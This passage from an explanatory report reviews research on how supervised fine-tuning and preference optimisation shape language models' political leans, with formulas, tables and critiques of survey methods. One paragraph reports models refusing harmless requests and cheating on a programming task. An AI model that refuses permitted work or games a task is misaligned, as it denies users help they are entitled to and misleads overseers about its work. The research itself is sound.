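$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\right]\right)$$

where $\pi$ is an answer's probability in the model being trained, $\pi_0$ its probability in the model at the start of the stage, $\beta$ a constant and $\sigma$ the logistic function. Suppose an update doubles the probability of every answer that favours immigration. If both answers in a pair favour it, the update adds log 2 to both terms and the difference stays the same. The pair gives the model no reason to favour immigration more or less. If the preferred answer is also longer or more polite, though, the pair does reward length or politeness.

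Most pairs in both datasets are of this kind. Bhatia and colleagues found that preferred and rejected answers differed mainly in length, tone and writing style, and only slightly in stance. Ordinary preference data are therefore much better suited to teaching a model a style of answering than a position on immigration.

Google DeepMind reports a similar result for behaviour unrelated to surveys. Its interpretability team applied only supervised fine-tuning to the pre-trained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared them with the released models. Both sets of models refused harmless requests, gave unsafe answers and cheated on a programming task at very similar rates. The team doesn't claim that the result holds for other model families, and it didn't test political opinions.

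### When the preferred answer takes the other side

Bhatia and colleagues built a dataset to test whether preference training can change a model's stance at all. They used Qwen2.5-72B to write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting the topic and one opposing it. In one version of the dataset, the supporting answer was always marked as preferred. In the other, the opposing answer was.

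On immigration, DPO raised the WildChat-tuned Llama's support by 0.53 in the first version and its opposition by 0.46 in the second. The corresponding increases were 0.15 and 0.02 with SimPO, and 0.00 and 0.08 with PPO. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the differences to the algorithms. PPO penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, and SimPO stops widening the preferred answer's lead once it reaches a set margin. But they also used a learning rate 20 times higher for DPO than for the other two, which could explain part of its larger effect.

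PPO doesn't always preserve the earlier stance either. When applied after fine-tuning on Alpaca, it raised opposition to immigration by 0.37, more than DPO did (0.26). The published figures for this test are identical for Llama and Qwen, presumably by mistake, so it isn't clear which model they describe.

The results by topic also help distinguish a lean toward one stance from a habit of sounding supportive. The table shows how much DPO raised the share of the preferred stance in two models already trained on WildChat.

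| Topic | Llama 3B, support preferred | Llama 3B, opposition preferred | Qwen 4B, support preferred | Qwen 4B, opposition preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Immigration | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Progressive economic and social policies | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.23 |
| Climate change action | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| Death penalty | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.50 |

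Qwen moved further towards the left-wing side than towards the right-wing side on all five topics. On the death penalty, the left-wing side is opposition, so a general habit of sounding supportive can't explain the pattern. Llama's results are more mixed, but it too moved much further against the death penalty than in favour of it. Both models may have leaned left even when their answers were neutral. Or Qwen2.5-72B, which wrote all the training answers, may have argued more clearly for the left-wing side.

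### Training on survey answers

WildChat and Alpaca teach opinions only by accident. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained base models directly on OpinionQA questions to which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, mostly give different answers. They made 11 versions of the training data, in which the first group's share of the answers rises from 0 to 100%. They then measured how often a trained model sided with each group:

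$$\text{agreement} = \frac{n_1}{n_1+n_2}$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of questions on which the model gives the most common answer of the first and second group, respectively. The base models were not scored because they picked the first answer option on at least 94.9% of the questions.

On questions that the training data covered, agreement was more lopsided than in the data. Some of this is expected, because counting only a model's most probable answer exaggerates any majority. But the effect remained when Liu and colleagues used the full answer distributions.

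The models' answers also moved towards those of the favoured group on questions that the training data didn't cover, though less strongly. This suggests the models had learned something more general than a list of answers.

Supervised fine-tuning was also the easiest way to undo a political lean. Liu and colleagues further trained 11 copies of Llama 3.1 8B whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. A second round of fine-tuning on a roughly balanced mixture brought every copy back to about 0.5. DPO on a balanced mixture changed them little, and the most one-sided copies needed a clear majority of opposing answers. This agrees with Bhatia and colleagues' finding that preference optimisation tends to preserve what a model learned in fine-tuning.

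Two models with similar scores can also differ in how easily an instruction changes their answers. Among models that leaned Democratic after two stages of training, an instruction to choose the Republican answer changed 39% of the relevant answers if the first stage had left the model neutral, but 14% if the first stage had already made it lean Democratic.

A model can pass on its political lean even through training data that contains no political questions. Liu and colleagues had models with opposite leans answer 5,000 questions from each of three collections, which covered pronouns, general knowledge and school mathematics. They then trained smaller models on the answers. On the opinion questions, the smaller models differed in the same direction as the models they learned from. A developer who removes every political conversation from synthetic training data may still pass on the lean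 of the model that wrote the rest.

### The lean in the training data

The base model may also have a political lean before post-training begins. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) examines OLMo 3, whose developer publishes the data from each training stage. The study used language models to classify large samples of documents from that data as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

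| OLMo 3 training data | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main pre-training data | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Later pre-training data | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| DPO | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Post-training data contain a smaller share of political documents, but those documents lean more strongly to the left. Ceron and colleagues also calculated a stance on eight policy issues, from the number of documents that support a policy ($S$) and the number that oppose it ($O$):

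$$\text{stance} = \frac{S-O}{S+O}$$

In counts labelled as coming from OLMo 2, the previous generation, 413 documents in the main pre-training sample support a restrictive migration policy and 588 oppose it, a stance of −0.17. In the fine-tuning sample, 17 support it and 87 oppose it, a stance of −0.67. For OLMo 3, the fine-tuning data had a significantly stronger stance than the pooled pre-training data on five of the eight issues, including migration. The DPO data had a significantly stronger stance than the pre-training data on three. On each issue, all the datasets leaned in the same direction.

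They then measured the models' own stances with the 239 ProbVAA statements. They combined six wordings of each statement with 12 instructions and sampled every combination 30 times. The base and tuned versions of OLMo 3 leaned in the same direction on all eight issues and differed only in strength, although the base model's lean was not significant on two issues. For example, the models favoured environmental protection and a larger welfare state, and opposed restrictive migration policy.

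Across the eight issues, the base model's stances correlated at 0.91 with those in the later pre-training data. After supervised fine-tuning, its stances correlated at 0.96 with those in the fine-tuning data. Ceron and colleagues stress that these correlations don't prove that the data caused the stances. With only eight issues, the 95% confidence intervals (0.59 to 0.98 and 0.80 to 0.99) are also too wide to show that the link became closer.

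The correlations cannot show which stage's data mattered either. All the datasets lean the same way, so a model that had learned its positions entirely from pre-training would probably still correlate strongly with the fine-tuning data. Correlations also do not measure the overall strength of the stances, so they would stay the same if fine-tuning made every stance twice as strong.

The base model's weaker stances may partly be attenuation, since Ceron and colleagues found its answers less consistent than those of the tuned versions.

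The result for OLMo can be reconciled with Bhatia and colleagues' conclusion that supervised fine-tuning largely determines a model's values. Pre-training may give the model a direction, and fine-tuning may then determine how often and how strongly the model expresses it. Bhatia and colleagues studied only post-training and left the influence of pre-training open.

### What the stage can't tell us

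A change in an answer during supervised fine-tuning doesn't by itself show whether the model learned a value or a response style. Llama learned to stay neutral when it was fine-tuned on examples from WildChat, and other models learned to side with Democrats or Republicans when they were fine-tuned on survey answers. Preference optimisation can likewise reward a polite tone or opposition to abortion, depending on how the two answers in each pair differ.

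Each study leaves out some of the checks that could separate the explanations. Bhatia and colleagues used free text, so a preference for a letter or a position can't have affected their results. But they didn't ask the same question in opposite directions. Some of their questions are worded against the topic, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", where "yes" counts as opposition, but they don't report how many. They also separated refusals from balanced answers in WildChat but not in the models' own output, so we can't tell which of the two became rarer during preference training.

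Ceron and colleagues reversed the statements, but in only two of the six wordings (the negation and the opposite). By the formula for partly balanced questionnaires, a third of the effect of any habit of agreeing would remain in a statement's average, although some of it should cancel out between statements for and against a policy. They also measured only whether the models agreed or disagreed with statements, not what the models write freely.

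Liu and colleagues had their models answer the opinion questions by picking a numbered option. They list robustness checks for random seeds, prompt templates, added training data and different starting models, but mention no test with reordered options or reversed questions. If one group's most common answers tend to come earlier in the list, a model could learn to pick early options and appear to share that group's opinions on new questions too.

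## Does the leftward shift after instruction tuning survive the checks?

The leftward shift is the best-documented change after post-training. Researchers have tested it with reordered options, reworded instructions, reversed statements and free-text answers, but usually on different models, so any conclusion has to combine results across models.

### Three pairs of models on an election survey

Aldahoul and colleagues make the clearest before-and-after comparison. They used policy questions from the Cooperative Election Study, which surveyed 60,000 US voters around the 2022 elections and again in 2024. A typical question asks whether the respondent supports a ban on assault rifles. They prompted the model to pretend to be a US voter and answer in one word.

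The researchers compared the base and tuned versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They asked each version every question ten times, five with "Support" listed first and five with "Oppose" first, and used its most frequent answer. They scored these answers using principal component analysis, which finds the combination of questions on which voters differ most. On the resulting scale for 2022, strong Democrats average −3.06 and strong Republicans about +4.2.

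| Model | Shift to the left, 2022 questions | Shift to the left, 2024 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 3 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.4 | 3.0 |

Qwen's shift on the 2022 questions covered almost half the distance between strong Republicans and strong Democrats. The tuned models all scored about −2.75 on the 2022 questions and between −1.84 and −2.66 on the 2024 ones, where strong Democrats average −2.53. Most of the base models' scores were within about a point of the average for people who identify with neither party. The exception was the base Llama, which scored −1.73 on the 2022 questions and so was already between weak and strong Democrats.

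Aldahoul and colleagues also report that tuning made the models' positions more consistent. They coded each conservative answer as +1 and each liberal answer as −1, then calculated the variance. If $p$ is the share of conservative answers, this variance is

$$4p(1-p)$$

The variance depends only on how one-sided the answers are. A model with an even mix of liberal and conservative answers gets the maximum variance of 1, even if its answer to each question stays the same under every wording. The drop in variance after tuning therefore reflects the same leftward shift and isn't separate evidence of firmer views.

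The published variances and percentages are enough to work out how many answers changed. They fit the following counts for 2022. The lean is the share of liberal answers minus the share of conservative ones.

| Model | Conservative answers, base | Conservative answers, tuned | Lean, base | Lean, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 3 | 17 of 41 | 9 of 42 | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 12 of 46 | 8 of 46 | 0.48 | 0.65 |
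| Qwen 2.5 7B | 21 of 45 | 9 of 46 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

Llama gave only four fewer conservative answers after instruction tuning. A different set of questions could easily have erased a difference that small, although Llama also shifted left on the 2024 questions.

### The order of the options and the wording of the instruction

A preference for the first option can't explain these shifts, because more than 85% of the most frequent answers in all three base models were the same in both option orders. Aldahoul and colleagues left out Mistral Nemo because its base version's answers depended completely on the order of the options. After tuning, its answers still changed considerably when the options were shuffled, with a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.5 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

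The researchers tested the wording of the instruction on 43 tuned models, using 92 questions from both surveys. They replaced "pretend" with three other phrasings, dropped the role of a voter, or asked the model to answer "as an LLM". They then compared the answers with the originals using Cohen's kappa, which has the same scale. They averaged the results over the 33 models that took a side on at least half of the questions under every instruction.

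| Tuned model | Voter role, reworded | No role | "As an LLM" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 3 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| Average of 33 models | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.62 |

If a model answers "Support" half of the time, a kappa of 0.77 means about 88% of its answers stay the same, and a kappa of 0.52 means 76% do. Aldahoul and colleagues describe the positions as essentially invariant to the phrasing, which is fair for Qwen and for the average, but Falcon would have changed about a quarter of its answers.

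The rewording test included no base models, so it can't show whether the shift itself survives rewording. It also left the policies unchanged, so it can't detect a habit of answering "Support".

### Answering as a voter and answering as an assistant

Some assistants take sides more often when they play a voter. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave usable answers to 77% of the questions when the researchers reworded the voter role, 36% when they dropped the role and 15% when they asked it to answer as an LLM. For Microsoft's Phi 4, the figures were 63%, 58% and 27%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had no usable answers in any of these comparisons.

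When addressed as LLMs, GPT 5.4 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet still took a side on 98% of the questions. But GPT 5.4's agreement with its original answers was 0.55, down from 0.80 under the reworded voter role. Since it almost never refused, most of this drop must come from answers that changed sides.

A user who asks an assistant for its own view may therefore get a different answer from the one in the survey, or none. Aldahoul and colleagues acknowledge this limit by calling their results role-conditioned, meaning that they describe what a model answers in a given role. The average kappa of 0.72 without a role suggests that the instruction to pretend didn't create the lean in most models, but for models like Gemini 2.5 Flash, the survey score is weak evidence of how they answer in ordinary use.

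### Free text and reversed statements

*Only a Little to the Left* adds the checks that are missing from the election-survey comparison. It covers the base and tuned versions of four models, Falcon 7B, Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B. The researchers took 89 statements from the Political Compass Test and the World Values Survey, and GPT-4 wrote a paraphrase of each and a version taking the opposite political side. Each version appeared with ten openings, such as "Give your opinion on the provided statement", and nine of them let the model write freely.

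A classifier then labelled each answer as agreement ($A$), disagreement ($D$) or neutral ($N$), and the researchers calculated

$$B = \frac{A-D}{A+D+N}$$

separately for left-wing statements ($B_L$) and right-wing ones ($B_R$). The political score is

$$\frac{B_R - B_L}{2}$$

which runs from −1 (left) to +1 (right). A model that agrees with everything has $B_L = B_R = 1$ and scores 0. The subtraction removes a habit of agreeing in the same way as the trait formula for forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, and it works even if there are more statements on one side than on the other.

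The base models scored around zero, and tuning moved the score to the left in all three families. No model was clearly on the right, and the most left-leaning ones were about halfway to the left end of the scale. These scores are the best evidence that the shift is more than a response style, because they come mostly from free text and cancel out a general habit of agreeing.

The base models' political leaning before tuning is less certain. The base version of Llama 2 7B was moderately left-wing when the prompt opened with "Give your opinion on the provided statement", but strongly right-wing when it opened with "Please respond to the provided statement". With the second opening, the tuned version leaned left. The researchers also discarded about a third of all answers because the classifier wasn't confident enough about them, and they kept far fewer from the base models. A base model's score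 may therefore reflect the unusual cases in which it wrote a clear answer.

The size of the lean also depends on the questionnaire. GPT-3.5 looked further left on the Political Compass Test than on the World Values Survey. In one example, it agreed that people who can work but refuse to "should not expect society's support", and also that the government should take more responsibility for providing for everyone. A person could hold both views, but a model that tends to agree with statements would also accept both. GPT-4 scored close to the centre, which could reflect centrist views or frequent neutral answers.

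### Could tuning have revealed a lean that was already there?

The shift could also be an effect of attenuation if the base model already leaned left but gave answers too noisy to show it.

Suppose a model responds to the content of some questions and answers the rest at random. On the questions it responds to, it takes the left-wing side 80% of the time and the right-wing side 20%, a lean of 0.6. The random answers split evenly and add nothing. If $r$ is the share of questions it responds to, then

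$$\text{measured lean} = r \times \text{lean}$$

Suppose a model leans left by 0.6 on the questions whose content it responds to, both before and after tuning. If the base model responds to the content of 30% of the questions, it scores 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. If tuning raises this share to 95%, the score rises to 0.57. A researcher would see a leftward shift of 0.39, although tuning only made the model better at answering questions.

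A score near zero is weak evidence against this. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, reconstructed the scoring of the Political Compass Test from 372 random sets of answers. They point out that on this test, too, random answers and a habit of picking the first option average out to the centre, while a habit of agreeing may not. A single run is also noisy. The variance they calculate for random answers implies a typical distance of about 2 points from the centre of the economic axis, which runs from −10 to +10.

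Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, found signs of such a hidden lean. Base models were close to the centre on three political orientation tests, but leaned mildly left on three other measures:

- whether their text used phrases typical of Democrats in Congress, such as "gun violence", or of Republicans, such as "balanced budget"
- whether their policy recommendations were left-wing or right-wing
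- whether they wrote more positively about left-wing or right-wing public figures

Rozado suggests that base models often answer the tests incoherently, and that this makes their measured lean noisy and pulls it toward the center. The three other measures use longer texts, which are closer to what a base model has learned to produce.

The mild lean could also come from the measures themselves. Rozado mentions that phrases typical of Democrats may be more common in everyday English, in which case almost any text would look slightly Democratic. GPT-4o-mini, itself a tuned model, judged the recommendations and the tone, so both results depend on where it places the centre. These problems affect the neutral point more than the comparison between base and tuned models. Combining all four methods, Rozado found that every base model leaned less than every tuned assistant.

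### Is random noise enough?

The election survey allows a rough test of this explanation. If tuning only removed random noise, the base model's lean divided by the tuned model's lean gives the share of questions whose content the base model responded to. (This assumes that the tuned model responded to the content of all of them. If it didn't, the base model's share would be lower still.) Random answers match across the two option orders only half of the time, so this share also predicts how often the base model's answers should agree between orders:

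$$\text{agreement} = r + \frac{1-r}{2}$$

| Base model | Share of questions answered by content | Predicted agreement between orders |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 3 | 30% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73% | 87% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 11% | 55% |

The actual agreement was above 85% for all three, so random noise could explain Llama's small shift but not the much larger shifts of Falcon and Qwen. The base versions of those two gave far more stable answers than they would have if noise had caused the shifts.

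However, a model that habitually answers "Support" would also give the same answers in both orders, and it can look centrist. For example, if "Support" were the liberal answer to 25 of 46 questions and the conservative answer to the other 21, a model that always answered "Support" would look close to the center.

| Model | Supports liberal proposals | Supports conservative proposals | Conservative answers in total |
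|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "Support" | 25 of 25 | 21 of 21 | 21 of 46 |
| Has mixed views | 14 of 25 | 10 of 21 | 21 of 46 |
| Leans left | 21 of 25 | 5 of 21 | 9 of 46 |

The first two models have the same total, close to the base Qwen's 21 of 45, but they differ in the two middle columns. Aldahoul and colleagues don't report how often each base model answered "Support", so we can't tell from their results whether Falcon and Qwen started from mixed views or from a preference for a word. Counting the existing answers separately for liberal and conservative proposals would show which.

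A preference for one word is a much less likely explanation for the tuned models. A model that always gave the same word would give only 20% conservative answers if that word were the liberal answer to about 80% of the questions. In the examples the researchers print, the liberal answer is sometimes "Yes" and sometimes "No". GPT-4o answered "Yes" to banning assault rifles and "No" to making concealed-carry permits easier to get. The tuned models in *Only a Little to the Left* also leaned left after the scoring had removed the effect of any general habit of agreeing.

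### Revealed, strengthened or created

The evidence that the lean existed before tuning is strongest for OLMo 3. Its base version leaned the same way as the tuned version on all eight policy issues that Ceron and colleagues examined, though the base version's answers were less consistent. Llama 3.1 70B also fits this pattern, since its base version gave liberal answers to 34 of the 46 questions from 2022.

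Tuning can also change a model's political lean rather than just reveal it, since Bhatia et al. and Liu et al. trained models towards either side. Rozado includes two experimental models, LeftwingGPT and RightwingGPT, whose policy recommendations were mostly left-wing and right-wing respectively. Ordinary training data rarely favour one side as heavily as the data used in these experiments.

The three possibilities probably apply to different degrees in different models. For Llama 3.1 70B and OLMo 3, tuning seems mainly to have strengthened or clarified a lean the base model already had. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the base model's survey answers hardly lean at all, so either tuning created most of the lean or a fixed habit of answering had hidden it.

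This distinction matters more for where the lean came from than for whether the tuned model has a value. A lean that appears only under some openings, as in the base Llama 2 7B, isn't stable across wordings, so it isn't a value under the definition used here. If tuning makes such a lean stable, the tuned model has a value that the base model lacked, even if the lean's direction came from pre-training.

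### Conversations, bills and court cases

A lean in survey answers should also appear when people use the models in other ways. Aldahoul and colleagues took 1,019 political conversations between US users and ChatGPT from the WildChat collection and put each user's opening question to five newer models. Three other language models judged every reply without being told which model had written it. The table uses the majority verdict for the 883 conversations on which all three gave a valid judgement.

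| Model | Conservative | Neutral | Liberal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ChatGPT replies | 6.5% | 80.8% | 12.8% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 6.0% | 64.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.9% | 76.2% | 20.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.8% | 79.6% | 17.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4.1% | 79.4% | 16.6% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 13.4% | 66.2% | 20.4% |

Most replies were neutral. Among the rest, liberal replies outnumbered conservative ones for every model, by about six to one for Claude and three to two for Grok. The lean therefore appears outside questionnaires too, though only in a minority of replies. The judges agreed only weakly (an average kappa of 0.38), and they were tuned models, so a shared standard of neutrality could skew all the figures. Because the test included no base models, it is evidence of the lean but not of a shift after tuning.

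The lean largely disappeared when Aldahoul and colleagues asked their panel of models to vote on 1,221 bills from Congress and 1,749 Supreme Court cases. On the court cases, the models sided with the typical Republican-appointed and Democratic-appointed justices about equally often. They point out that the text of a bill or case rarely makes clear which side is the conservative one. Song and colleagues found something similar for values, where tuning made the answers more orderly mainly on items whose purpose was easy to recognise. The result could also be attenuation, because a model that can't identify which outcome its usual side would favour has to guess, which makes its votes look moderate.

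### Overall lean and single issues

A model can lean left overall without taking a left-wing position on every issue. Aldahoul and colleagues also scored each tuned model by topic, on a scale where 0 is the average strong Democrat and 1 the average strong Republican.

| | Immigration, 2022 | Immigration, 2024 | Abortion, 2022 | Abortion, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median voter | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
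| Falcon 3 | 0.94 | 0.41 | 1.23 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.94 | −0.04 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.00 | −0.04 | −0.09 | 0.17 |

On the 2022 questions, the tuned Falcon scored close to strong Republicans on immigration and beyond them on abortion, although its overall score was close to that of strong Democrats. On the 2024 questions, its immigration score matched the median voter's, and Llama's moved from the Republican end of the scale to the Democratic end. Much of this instability probably comes from having so few questions. The 2022 survey has only four on immigration, and many models score exactly 0, 0.50 or 0.94, so a single answer may move a model halfway across the scale.

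These scores don't support the claim that tuning gave the models a left-wing view of immigration. Only Qwen was on the left in both years, and there are no base scores by topic to compare it with. Across all the models, the positions furthest to the left were on topics such as healthcare, government spending and climate. On immigration and gun control, most models were between the two parties.

### How far the evidence reaches

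The leftward shift in the overall score is well established for the seven pairs in these two comparisons. The order of the options doesn't explain it in the three pairs from the election survey, and a general habit of agreeing doesn't explain it in the four pairs tested with reversed statements. The two sets of checks cover different models and questions, so no pair went through both. The size of the shift is much less certain than its direction, because it depends on the questionnaire, the role in the prompt and how the researchers score a base model that rarely answers clearly.

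All seven pairs date from 2023 and 2024. OLMo 3 is newer, but its base version already leaned in the same direction. Aldahoul and colleagues' wider panel includes GPT 5.4, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and other assistants from 2026, which newer models have since overtaken. On the 2022 election questions, every model they scored was on the Democratic side, with Claude 4.6 Sonnet among the closest to the centre. But they tested these assistants only in their finished form. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't normally release the base versions of their leading models, so outside researchers can't measure how far tuning moved them.
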